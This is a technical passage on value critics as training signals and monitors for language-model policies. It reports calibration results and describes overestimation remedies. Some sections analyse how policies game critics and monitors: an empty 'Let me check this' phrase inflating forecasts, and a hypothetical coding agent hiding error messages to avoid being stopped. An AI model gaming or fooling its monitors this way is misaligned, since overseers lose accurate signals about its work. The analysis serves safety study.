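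### Hard problems early, failing attempts late

The full results of Li and colleagues' test on partial solutions, introduced earlier, show when a critic begins to distinguish between attempts. The table compares the critic's AUC over all attempts with its AUC among attempts at the same problem. The fourth column gives the share of variation in the critic's scores that comes from differences between problems.

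| Tokens read | AUC, all attempts | AUC, same problem | Score variation between problems | Attempts already finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% | 0.4% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% | 14.1% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 92.4% | 39.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% | 61.5% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 90.4% | 76.2% |

The overall AUC is high from the start partly because all eight attempts had the same result on 82 of the 128 problems. A critic that recognizes those problems can rank their attempts against the rest without following the reasoning. The same-problem AUC is computed on the other 46 problems.

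The early score shows which problems are hard, but deciding which attempt to stop requires waiting. By 4,096 tokens, the AUC among attempts at the same problem was 0.836, but more than three-fifths of the attempts had already finished. A warning could help only those still running without an answer, and the critic ranked them about as well, with an AUC of 0.844 on 30 problems. Since the limit was 5,120 tokens, stopping a bad attempt then would save at most a fifth of its token budget.

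The low early AUC may not be due to errors in the critic's forecasts. In the counting problem, every attempt has a 60% chance of success until the policy reaches the overlap, so even a perfect critic would have a same-problem AUC of 0.5 up to that point. Comparing scores with final outcomes therefore can't distinguish a bad forecast from an outcome that is still undetermined. Monte Carlo tests can make this distinction, and they show that critics also miss changes in the chance of success that have already happened.

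Attempts cut off by the token limit make the critic's ranking look somewhat better than it is, because few of them were correct and they are easy to rank below finished attempts at the same problem. In a larger test, the critic that Li's team eventually used had a same-problem AUC of 0.837 on all attempts and 0.746 on finished ones. Ranking shorter attempts higher gave an AUC of 0.583 on all attempts, so the critic had learned much more than length.

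The same test covered nine versions of the critic from one training run. Overall AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.965, and same-problem AUC from 0.765 to 0.842. The scale of the outputs was much less stable, which explains the wide range of best cut-offs mentioned earlier. The sharpest change came between training steps 200 and 300:

| Measure | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all attempts | 0.923 | 0.930 |
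| Explained variance | 0.460 | 0.521 |
| Best cut-off | 0.462 | 1.082 |
| Outputs below 0 or above 1 | 4.4% | 55.6% |
| Correct attempts among those scored above 0.5215 | 79.6% | 54.0% |

The critic improved on the measures that developers usually watch. But if an overseer had kept accepting attempts scored above 0.5215, the share of accepted answers that were wrong would have risen from one in five to nearly one in two. The overseer can correct the cut-off with a fresh sample of outcomes, but mistakes about whether a step helped or hurt are harder to fix. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves every rise a rise and every fall a fall, so the critic itself has to improve.

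### Adding up evidence token by token

Defenders of critics argue that developers have built and trained them badly. Some evidence from outside language models supports this. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) studied continuous control, where a policy chooses quantities such as motor forces. They got a basic learning method to match or beat PPO by giving the critic more updates in each round of training. This shows that better value estimates can matter a great deal to training, but it doesn't settle whether a critic can follow a long piece of reasoning.

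For reasoning, Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic around how a correct forecast should change. This change is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. At the fork in the counting problem, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. There, 90% of the attempts that eventually succeed subtract the overlap, compared with 15% of those that fail. Subtracting it is therefore six times as common in successful attempts, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 6. The new odds are 9, which is a probability of 0.9, the value used for that branch earlier.

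Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. With logit V for the logarithm of the odds, the rule for a token a_t is

logit V(s_{t+1}) − logit V(s_t) = log [P(a_t | s_t, success) / P(a_t | s_t, failure)]

A standard critic produces a separate forecast at every token, and nothing in its design links one forecast to the next. The critic in TPPO, a version of PPO, instead outputs an increment at each token, adds up the increments so far and converts the total into a probability. It still learns only from final outcomes. The formula holds for true values, but the TPPO paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee the learned increments are correct.

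The new critic was only slightly better at judging the direction of individual steps. With the policy held fixed, it agreed with the Monte Carlo estimates 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. On changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. The gap was wider when each critic trained alongside its own policy, ranging from 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points over the last four checkpoints. A monitor that gets the direction right 53% or 54% of the time is still close to useless for judging individual steps.

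Policies trained with the new critic improved much more. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% over seven maths tests, compared with 37.5% with standard PPO. The estimated advantages also had the right sign more often, by 15 to 20 percentage points, but much of that gain could come from the limits on the critic's output, without any improvement in how accurately it evaluates individual steps. With λ = 1, the advantage is the outcome minus the forecast, so any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage after a success and a negative one after a failure. The new critic's outputs always lie in that range, while a standard critic's can fall outside it.

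### Forecasting with categories

*Start Classifying* (2026) attributes the problem to how critics are trained. It argues that networks trained with squared error often end up poorly calibrated, even though that loss has the right optimum. In its tests, standard critics were overconfident about partial solutions that were likely to fail, which is where an overseer most needs a low forecast.

The proposed critic, HL-Gauss, divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and assigns a probability to each. During training, a bell curve spreads the target over neighbouring bins, and the less probability the critic puts on those bins, the higher its loss. Its forecast is the probability-weighted average of the bin values, which PPO uses as usual.

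On a shared set of partial solutions, this critic had a better Brier score and a lower calibration error than a standard one. Training also went better, with a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rising from 15.88% to 18.74% and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries rising from 38.48% to 48.06%.

Smoothing the targets seems to matter more than using categories. A critic with two categories, success and failure, raised the share of problems solved at least once to 45.67%, but average accuracy was slightly lower than with a standard critic. Using many bins but putting the whole target in one lowered average accuracy further, to 14.86%. The results support using categorical critics to get better probabilities. But a better Brier score doesn't show that the forecast falls when a particular step goes wrong, so the objection about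 step direction remains.

### Critics that reason before they answer

The critic that Shan and colleagues trained to reason before giving a score first learned the format from examples written by GPT-5. It then practised on real outcomes with a reward of

1 − (outcome − forecast)²

This is 1 minus the squared error that standard critics learn to reduce. Adding the policy's size and recent average success rate to the critic's instructions lowered the trained critic's mean squared error from 0.058 to 0.051.

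The test of whether each critic could choose between steps used several sampled next segments of a solution, with Monte Carlo estimates to identify the best one. The table shows how often each critic gave that segment the highest score.

| Candidate segments | Guessing | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

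This is the strongest evidence that better critics can judge individual steps. The standard critic also did better here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but choosing between alternative segments from the same point is a different task from detecting whether one solution has improved or worsened since an earlier point. A critic that picks the better of two segments 71% of the time could help a policy search for good solutions, but an overseer who relied on it to decide when to stop attempts would still make many mistakes.

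In one worked example, the reasoning critic gave a correct partial solution a score of 0.6. When the policy then wrongly dismissed a valid answer, the critic identified the error and lowered the score to 0.1. An overseer needs to see such large drops, but smaller ones may not show up because the critic gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10, which correspond to probabilities 0.1 apart. The critic's typical error is also large. On familiar problems, its mean squared error was 0.053, or about 0.23 on the probability scale, compared with about 0.26 for the standard critic.

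The advantage was larger on less familiar material. On graduate-level science questions, the reasoning critic's mean squared error was 0.030, about half the standard critic's 0.058. But each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO, and the final policy was only 1.5 percentage points more accurate (51.9% compared with 50.4%). The extra computation may not be worthwhile for a developer who wants only a better policy, but it could be if the critic also serves as a monitor after training.

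### Giving a forecast less weight when it is unreliable

Liu and colleagues took another approach, called SCALE, in which the critic has two outputs. One estimates the expected return. The other, like the separate monitoring output suggested earlier, is trained directly on final success or failure to predict the probability of completing the task. During training, an action gets extra credit if this probability later rises and loses credit if it falls.

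They also reduce the extra credit when the forecasts are poor. For each batch, they calculate the Brier score BS, the explained variance EV and the success rate S̄. The reliability weight is

c = clip(1 − BS / [S̄(1 − S̄)]) × clip(EV)

where "clip" replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. The quantity S̄(1 − S̄) is the Brier score from always forecasting the batch's success rate. The weight is therefore zero unless the critic beats that constant forecast and also has positive explained variance.

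In the earlier example, all three forecasters face a success rate of 60%, so the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.24. Forecaster A always forecasts 0.6 and gets a weight of zero. Forecaster B, whose forecasts are calibrated for easy and hard tasks, scores 0.375 on both parts and gets a weight of 0.14. The overconfident Forecaster C would get some weight from explained variance alone, but its Brier score is worse than the constant forecast's, so its weight is zero.

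The table shows how removing parts of SCALE affected an 8-billion-parameter model's average success rates on two benchmarks. BFCL-v4 tests whether agents call software functions correctly, and AppWorld tests whether they can carry out tasks using simulated apps.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.75% | 49.12% |
| No reliability weight | 48.00% | 45.83% |
| No credit from the success forecast | 46.25% | 43.97% |
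| Credit from the next change in the forecast only | 39.75% | 31.14% |
| Standard PPO | 36.25% | 26.68% |

The weight added 3.75 percentage points on BFCL-v4 and 3.29 on AppWorld. The comparison between the third and fourth rows matters most for monitoring. The agent did worse when credit came only from the change in the forecast immediately after an action than when it got no credit from the forecast. Combining changes over many steps, up to the known outcome, made the forecast useful, but an overseer watching an agent live has only the changes so far.

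The reliability weight is also an average over a batch. Forecaster B gets a positive weight even though its forecasts depend only on the type of task and are therefore the same for good and bad steps. Liu's team prove that a low Brier score limits the critic's average error after each possible action, provided the batch covers the situations that the action leads to. This guarantee is weak at realistic scores. Even with ideal coverage, a Brier score of 0.15 guarantees only that the average error is below about 0.39, which is enough to identify the better of two actions only if their chances of success differ by more than 0.77.

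The weight would be more useful for monitoring if it were calculated by comparing attempts at the same task, with early and late decisions treated separately. This would require repeated attempts at each task, but good forecasts of task difficulty, or easy forecasts near the end, could no longer hide poor evaluations of the decisions in between.

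## When a policy has an incentive to exploit its critic

The errors described so far would exist even if nothing acted on the critic's output. Once the output affects which behaviour the policy produces, the errors are no longer random. Behaviour that the critic overrates becomes more common and behaviour that it underrates becomes rarer, so the critic ends up least reliable on the behaviour it evaluates most often. This can happen without the policy intending it or containing any information about the critic. The strength of the effect depends mainly on how the critic's output reaches the policy.

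### Choosing the highest score also chooses errors

Suppose a policy can continue in ten ways, each with a true success rate of 0.5. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its estimate for each option is right on average. But the highest of ten such errors is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the highest-rated option gets an average rating of about 0.65. An overseer who saw only that option would expect it to succeed 65% of the time, although its true success rate is 50%.

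This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Turner and Baker (2022) stress in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that it gets worse as the number of options grows. The middle column of the table continues the example. The last column is for a different critic, whose ratings are fine except that one option in 1,000 always fails yet gets a higher rating than any normal option.

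| Options compared | Average rating of the best-looking option (true rate 0.5) | Chance of choosing an option that always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 63% |

This flaw, like the rare dangerous states described earlier, would barely show in an ordinary test, because it adds at most about 0.001 to the critic's Brier score.

Choosing the highest-rated option also favors options that really are better, if there are any. Suppose the true success rates vary too, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-rated of ten options then has an average rating of 0.72 and an average true success rate of 0.61. Choosing by rating raises the true success rate by 11 percentage points, but the rating overstates that rate by another 11. If the options become more alike, as they may when a policy settles into one way of working, error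 accounts for more of the chosen option's apparent advantage.

The usual statistical remedy is to pull high estimates back towards the average. In this example, halving every estimate's distance from 0.5 gives the right answer, 0.61. Turner and Baker object that the remedy relies on correct assumptions about how much the true values vary and how large the errors are. A wide enough search will find options for which those assumptions are wrong.

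### A baseline gives the policy nothing to exploit

The safest way to use a critic in training is as a baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the outcome. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, adjust the policy's parameters in the direction

E[∇ log π(a | s) × (G − b(s))]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, G is the return and b(s) is the baseline. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases a quantity fastest. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, the baseline's part of the average is

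Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The baseline therefore drops out, however wrong it is.

This is why the badly wrong output of 0.2 at the fork in the counting problem left the average update unchanged.

A policy therefore gains nothing by reaching a state that the critic overrates. The actions that led there get credit according to the final outcome. The overestimate only lowers the credit for the next action, by the same amount whichever action the policy chooses.

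The baseline must not depend on the action, which is why POISE did badly when each attempt supplied its own baseline. The derivation also holds exactly for PPO only on the first update of each batch. After that, clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, which the baseline can change. But the critic's output at a state still influences only the choice made there, so the critic does not systematically pull the policy towards overrated states.

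### Bootstrapping gives credit for reaching overrated states

When λ is below 1, the estimated advantage includes the critic's outputs at later states, and the protection is incomplete. Let e(s) be the critic's error, V̂(s) − V(s). With no discounting, these errors change the average estimated advantage at step t by

−e(s_t) + (1 − λ) × [e(s_{t+1}) + λe(s_{t+2}) + λ²e(s_{t+3}) + …]

The first term depends only on the current state, so it cancels like any other baseline. The rest is undeserved credit for moving to states whose value the critic overestimates.

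Suppose the critic was trained on many good solutions that contain the words "Let me check this". Its output now rises from 0.6 to 0.75 after those words, even when no real check follows and the true chance of success stays at 0.6. At λ = 0, this error adds 0.15 to the estimated advantage of writing the empty phrase, and at λ = 1 it adds nothing. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, it adds 0.0075 if the critic's output returns to 0.6 after one token, 0.096 if that takes 20 tokens and 0.149 if it takes 100.

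A λ close to 1 therefore protects well against brief errors in the critic, but poorly against errors that last much longer than 1 / (1 − λ) tokens, which is 20 tokens for λ = 0.95. A long piece of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so a misleading early impression can last long enough for the policy to get credit for it.

Errors that bootstrapping copies into the critic's earlier forecasts can also add up. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, show that if training leaves a small mismatch at each step, the critic learns the expected return minus the discounted sum of the later mismatches. Without discounting, a mismatch of 0.001 per step in the same direction adds up to 0.2 over 200 steps.

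### Following the critic's slope

Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions such as motor forces, gives the critic much more influence. Its critic, Q(s, a), takes the state and the action as input. The algorithm calculates how a small change in the action would change the critic's output, then adjusts the policy to shift the action in the direction that raises that output. Outcomes affect the policy only through what the critic has learned from them.

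Suppose a robot applies a force a, the true value of that force is 0.8 − (a − 1)², and the critic overestimates it by 0.4(a − 1). The robot currently uses the best force, a = 1, where the critic's output is correct. But the critic's slope there is wrong. Its output keeps increasing until a = 1.2, so a policy trained to maximize that output moves to 1.2. The critic's output rises from 0.80 to 0.84, while the true value falls from 0.80 to 0.76. If the error sloped the other way, the policy would move to a = 0.8, with the same rise in the critic's output and the same fall in true value. Whichever way the error slopes, the policy moves towards the side where the critic's output is too high.

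Fujimoto and colleagues prove a general version. They compare the policy after a small step along the critic's slope, π_critic, with the policy after an equally large step along the true slope, π_true. With Q̂ for the critic's output and Q for the true value, averaged over states,

Q̂(π_critic) ≥ Q̂(π_true) ≥ Q(π_true) ≥ Q(π_critic)

The first inequality holds because a step along the critic's own slope raises its output the most of any small step of that size. The last holds for the same reason, with true values in place of the critic's. The middle one assumes that the critic doesn't underestimate π_true on average. Together they mean that the critic overestimates the policy that training actually produces. The bias from a single step may be tiny, but it can grow over many updates as the overrated actions become more common.

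"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tests whether the critic overestimates returns in practice. In its experiment, DDPG trained for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated robots that learn to hop and to walk. The critic's average output over 10,000 states was compared with the discounted returns from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated the returns on both tasks.

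### Rewarding the score and choosing by it

Using the critic's output as the reward removes the outcome from the policy's training. The best policy is then the one that produces the highest-rated text, whether or not it is correct, and the policy can find overrated phrases by trial and error. This process led the policy trained by Li's team to stop reasoning. If the critic no longer learns from outcomes, the pressure to exploit it is stronger than in DDPG, because nothing lowers the ratings that the policy has learned to inflate.

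An overseer can accidentally reward a policy for raising its critic's forecast. Suppose a monitor stops any training attempt whose forecast chance of success is below 0.5 and counts it as a failure. An attempt with a true chance of 0.45 and an accurate forecast earns nothing. If a reassuring phrase raises the forecast to 0.55, the attempt continues and earns 0.45 on average. PPO will reinforce the phrase even though the critic's output is neither the reward nor part of the advantage.

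Using a critic to choose among finished attempts also puts pressure on it, even if it plays no part in training. In best-of-n sampling, a system makes n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy stays the same, and n limits how much more common any kind of bad attempt can become. If one kind makes up one in a million of the policy's outputs, it can make up at most ten in a million of the outputs chosen from sets of ten. Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

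Retrying until the monitor approves an attempt is riskier, because the policy makes more attempts on hard tasks. In the earlier example, the policy succeeds 90% of the time on the 100 easy tasks and 30% of the time on the 100 hard ones. Suppose a monitor approves 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones.

| Rule | Approved results | Wrong results among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 116 | 8 | 6.9% |
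| Retry until approved | 200 | about 22 | 10.9% |

Both rows use the same policy and monitor. The error rate rises because retrying brings back the hard tasks that the monitor had screened out. If a task is impossible, the system makes ten attempts on average before the monitor approves one, which is certain to be wrong.

Developers apply the same pressure to whole policies when they save several versions during training and keep the one with the best monitor score. Averaging over thousands of test tasks removes random errors, but not errors that affect a whole version. If one version's writing style makes the critic's output 0.05 too high on every task, a larger test won't remove that error. When developers resume training from the chosen version and then choose again, these small unearned gains in score can build up.

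### Fresh outcomes bring overestimates down

In ordinary training, the critic keeps learning as the policy changes, which limits exploitation. Suppose the policy starts writing "Let me check this" in every solution because the critic overrates the phrase. Many of those solutions fail, the verifier labels them 0, and the critic's estimate after the phrase falls. If each batch removes a tenth of the remaining error, an overestimate of 0.15 drops below 0.02 after 20 batches.

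The correction works best in states the policy visits most often, so it mostly removes overestimates the policy has already found. An underestimate can last much longer, because the policy avoids the underrated behaviour and the critic rarely sees how it turns out. Overestimates the policy hasn't yet found also remain. Fujimoto and colleagues note that each critic update reduces the error on one small batch, with no guarantee about states outside it.

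A frozen critic gets no correction. If it outputs 0.75 after an empty phrase today, it will still output 0.75 after a million solutions have used the phrase and failed. Developers who freeze a critic at deployment and then use its score to retry or filter solutions, or to retrain the policy, are still selecting for high scores but no longer correcting the critic when those scores are too high. Even if the critic keeps training, new outcomes will confirm its overestimates when the verifier accepts the same bad work that the critic overrates.

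### Remedies for overestimation

Reinforcement-learning researchers met this problem long before language models. In Q-learning, the critic's training target includes the highest estimated value among the next available actions, so it has the same error as the ten-option example. Double Q-learning, from 2010, uses one critic to choose the action and another to evaluate it. In the ten-option example, if the second critic's errors are independent of the first's, its average rating for the chosen option is 0.5, the correct value.

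Fully independent critics are hard to get. Fujimoto's team tried a popular method that uses a slowly updated copy of the first critic as the second, and found little benefit because the policy changed so slowly that the two remained nearly the same. Two separately trained critics worked better, but they still learned from the same stored experience and helped set each other's targets, and some overestimation remained.

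The team's own method, Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3), trains two critics and uses the lower of their two outputs in the target:

y = r + γ × min(Q̂₁(s′, a′), Q̂₂(s′, a′))

With ten equally good options and independent errors, this lowers the average rating of the best-looking option from 0.65 to about 0.57. TD3 also updates the policy less often than the critics, so the critics' errors can shrink before they affect the policy. TD3 outperformed the leading methods of the time on all seven simulated control tasks.

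The lower of two estimates is too low on average for an option that nobody selected, averaging 0.44 in the example, where the true rate is 0.5. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because the policy avoids underrated actions, so the error doesn't spread through training. An overseer who wants a probability has less reason to accept it, because the forecast is too high when the policy chose from many options and too low when it had only one, and the overseer may not know which case applies.

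Overestimation is worse in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of past attempts. The policy may move towards actions that nobody tried, and there are no new outcomes to correct the critic if it overestimates their value. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty for high values to the critic's training, which lowers its estimates for actions unlike those in the data. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, describe CQL and similar methods as effective, but say they often require a lot of computation or are sensitive to their settings.

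Their own method, Ensemble Std, makes the amount of pessimism depend on how much the critics disagree. The target is

y = r + γ × (Q̂_min − α × σ)

where Q̂_min is the lowest of the critics' outputs, σ is the standard deviation of those outputs and α sets the size of the penalty. If two critics output 0.9 and 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.2, and with α = 0.2 the value used in the target is 0.46. If both output 0.5, it stays at 0.5.

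Soffair and Katz added this penalty to two leading methods, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, and tested both on six simulated movement tasks. At α = 0.2, the average improvement in reward was 18.5% for TD3 and 18.8% for Soft Actor-Critic. These figures are averages of the best-performing scores over five runs, so they contain some selection error of their own, though the comparison methods had the same advantage. Higher reward also doesn't show that the critics' values became accurate.

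An overseer could use disagreement between critics as a warning that a forecast is unreliable, and measuring it takes little compute. This warning fails when the critics share a mistake. Critics trained on the same solutions may all overrate the phrase "Let me check this", and their agreement then makes the forecast look more reliable than it is.

### Does the policy want a high score?

The analysis so far treats exploitation as a side effect of training or selection. A capable system might also come to pursue high scores as a goal, which would be more serious. Turner and Baker discuss this danger in designs where an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's only goal is a high grade. Someone who wants diamonds might build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce. The actor's goal is then a high prediction, and if the easiest way to get one is to find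 a plan whose diamond output the grader overestimates, the actor will look for such plans.

They illustrate the difference with two imaginary children. One child's mother makes him care about working hard and behaving well, while the other's makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first the two act alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and seems to rate plans involving the teacher slightly higher, so he spends less time working and more time near the gym. Much later, once he is far more intelligent than she is, he finds a meaningless pattern of scribbles that would make her rating jump from 9 to 10,000,000. The first child has no reason to look for such a pattern.

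Turner and Baker also question the idea of improving the grader as the actor improves, which assumes that checking a plan is easier than making one. They argue that this isn't true when the planner knows how the checker works and designs the plan to fool it. Another proposed fix is to limit the grade to between 0 and 1, as a success probability does automatically. This rules out a rating of 10 million, but they expect that many bad plans would still get the maximum. In a second essay, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022), Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. He expected the problem to be mild when the set of possible actions is small.

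The second essay also limits the argument to trained systems whose goal is a high evaluation. Turner doesn't object to grading a system's behaviour during training, because reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its goal. A person can likewise compare three plans by gut feeling and choose the best without making good gut feelings their goal in life. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, a follow-up, adds that an agent's values direct its search for plans, and the agent doesn't search for ways to exploit flaws in those values. On this view, the argument applies to a planner that searches for whatever its critic rates highest, but not to PPO's use of a critic.

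### Can a policy absorb its critic's flaws?

A policy might still learn a critic's mistakes without aiming for high scores, and two participants in an online forum debated whether it would. One argued that the gradients flowing from a critic to a policy carry a lot of information, including about the critic's weaknesses. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, training pushes the policy harder towards obtaining blue ones. A capable policy that later finds a bucket of blue paint might then paint its diamonds blue.

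The other replied that a policy acquires only the tendencies that training reinforced. A critic may rate counterfeit money as highly as real money. But if the policy never made counterfeit money in training, that rating never affected the policy, which therefore has no particular tendency to start.

Each participant is right about some algorithms. When the critic is only a baseline, its errors don't systematically bias the policy's updates, as the derivation shows. When advantages bootstrap, the policy can start to favor an overrated state only after some attempt has reached it, which supports the second participant. In DDPG, the update depends on the critic's slope, which reflects estimates for actions the policy hasn't tried. The robot in the earlier example moved towards an overrated force before using it. This supports the first participant, but only for actions close to familiar ones.

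They also disagreed about whether correcting the critic would stop the policy from habitually exploiting it. The first participant imagined a policy that finds a new flaw about every 100 updates and a critic that takes about 50 updates to unlearn each one. Every flaw gets fixed, but about half the time, training still rewards the general habit of trying strange tricks. The second expected the habit to fade because useful behaviour earns reward all the time. An experiment could test this by repeatedly correcting a critic's flaws and measuring whether the policy finds each new one faster.

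They did agree that an agent is optimizing its value function's output if it simulates possible futures and takes the action that leads to the highest output. Game-playing programs that combine a value network with a search through future moves work this way. Their search can expose the critic's errors as well as exploit them, because a line of play that reaches the end of the game replaces the critic's output with the real result. An agent that plans a year of business decisions can rarely check its critic this way.

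Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to Turner's argument in an exchange with the forum user cfoster0, collected in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*. Shah accepted that a system that optimizes evaluations has a problem, but argued that instilling the right values directly has a similar one. In his example, a mother who tries to make her child value hard work might instead produce a child who values difficulty, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah would have accepted the weaker conclusion that optimizing a grader has problems but might still be the best approach.

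Turner and Baker also claimed that such a design works against itself, because one part tries to trick the grader and another tries to avoid being tricked. Shah replied that an agent with no goal beyond the grade has no internal conflict. If it fools the grader, it has succeeded by its own standard, and its only conflict is with the people who built it. An agent that wants diamonds can also run into trouble. When it considers a cheaper process that leaves more impurities, it has to decide whether the result still counts as a diamond, and as it searches for efficiency it will find the cases where its concept is weakest.

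Shah's objection is a strong reply to the claim that people should give up on graders, but a weaker defense of using a critic as a monitor. An overseer needs the critic's output to remain accurate. A policy with slightly wrong values may leave it accurate, but a policy that pursues high outputs will not. Cfoster0 distinguished what a trained agent is motivated to do from how training produced that motivation. A developer can use a critic heavily in training and still want an agent that is indifferent to the critic's output.

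### Learned exploitation and deliberate modelling

A policy can exploit its critic through habits learned in training or by working out how the critic behaves. The difference affects which safeguards are likely to help.

In habitual exploitation, the policy repeats text that was reinforced before, such as an empty "Let me check this", and may contain no information about why it was reinforced. The habit takes many repetitions to form and starts close to the policy's existing behaviour. Developers can reduce it by keeping λ near 1, continuing to train the critic on fresh outcomes, and keeping a separate monitor out of the training loop. They can also look for it, because an exploited critic's forecasts will increasingly exceed the actual success rate.

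A policy can deliberately exploit its critic only if it has a model of the critic and a reason to use that model. A coding agent might infer from its instructions that a monitor stops jobs that look likely to fail, and then leave error messages out of its notes to keep the monitor's forecast of success high. It could do this the first time it had the chance, in a situation that never arose in training, and even if the critic had never been used to train it. A low rate of exploitation in past attempts would then be weak evidence about the next attempt.

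*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats the two routes as separate risk factors for any "helper" model that oversees or trains a main system. Exploitation is more likely if the helper directly provides the training signal, or if the main system has situational awareness, meaning that it understands its circumstances, including how people train and monitor it. Exploitation is less likely if the main system is trained toward a goal largely independent of the helper's output. The likelihood also depends on the main system's abilities, including how much computation it can spend on finding an exploit.

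A critic used only as a baseline does well on the first factor, because its errors never gave the policy systematic credit. This does not protect it on the second factor. If the policy has learned to pursue finishing the task, and it learns that a low forecast will end its attempt, it has a reason to keep the forecast high regardless of how the critic was used in training.

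## Critics compared with stated confidence and hidden-state probes

The simplest alternative to a critic is to ask the policy how likely it is to be right. After answering 60 to the counting problem, the policy might add "Confidence: 0.8". This verbalized confidence needs no second network, so it suits policies trained without a critic. It requires only the policy's output, so customers can use it even when a company keeps the weights private. The policy can also write out reasons its answer might be wrong before it gives a number, which a standard critic can't do.

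Without special training, a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing, for the stated confidence of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Ordinary training can also make stated confidence less informative. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 46.4% to 57.4%, while the AUC of its stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so nothing in the training keeps it accurate. Asking a model for its confidence is therefore useful only if developers can train it to give accurate probabilities.

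### A reward that favours the true probability

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance, who argued that a PPO critic converges to the probability of success, also derived a reward for verbalized confidence. In a simpler scheme they tried first, they told the model a threshold t for each question and gave it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Under these rules, a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. In practice, how often the model declined hardly changed with t.

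They then had the model always answer and state a probability p, and let software withhold the answer whenever p was below t. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld one 2t − 1. Let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

R = ∫₀ᵖ (2C − 1) dt + ∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = 2pC − p²

If q is the true probability that the answer is correct, C averages q, and the expected reward is

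E[R] = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

Only the last term contains p, and it is zero when p = q. The reward is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is highest when the forecaster reports its true probability. With q = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 0.9 gives 0.27 and stating 1 gives 0.20. The remaining term, q², increases with q, so the average reward is also higher for answers that are more likely to be correct.

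Damani and colleagues arrived at the same reward from another direction and called their method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Because C² = C,

2pC − p² = C − (p − C)²

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. With only the second term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani's team prove that adding the correctness term removes this incentive, provided the scoring rule's penalties are bounded. The logarithmic score's penalties are unbounded. If it replaced the squared error, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60% would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

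The balance between the two terms matters too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a version that weights correctness by α and one minus the squared error by 1 − α. The best p is still q for any α below 1. But at α = 0.2, the honest 60% answer earns 0.73 and the deliberately wrong one earns 0.80, so the model can again earn more by answering wrong on purpose. The guide also notes that a reward like this encourages calibration but can't guarantee it, so developers still need to check the trained model on fresh data.

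### A forecast that is also an action

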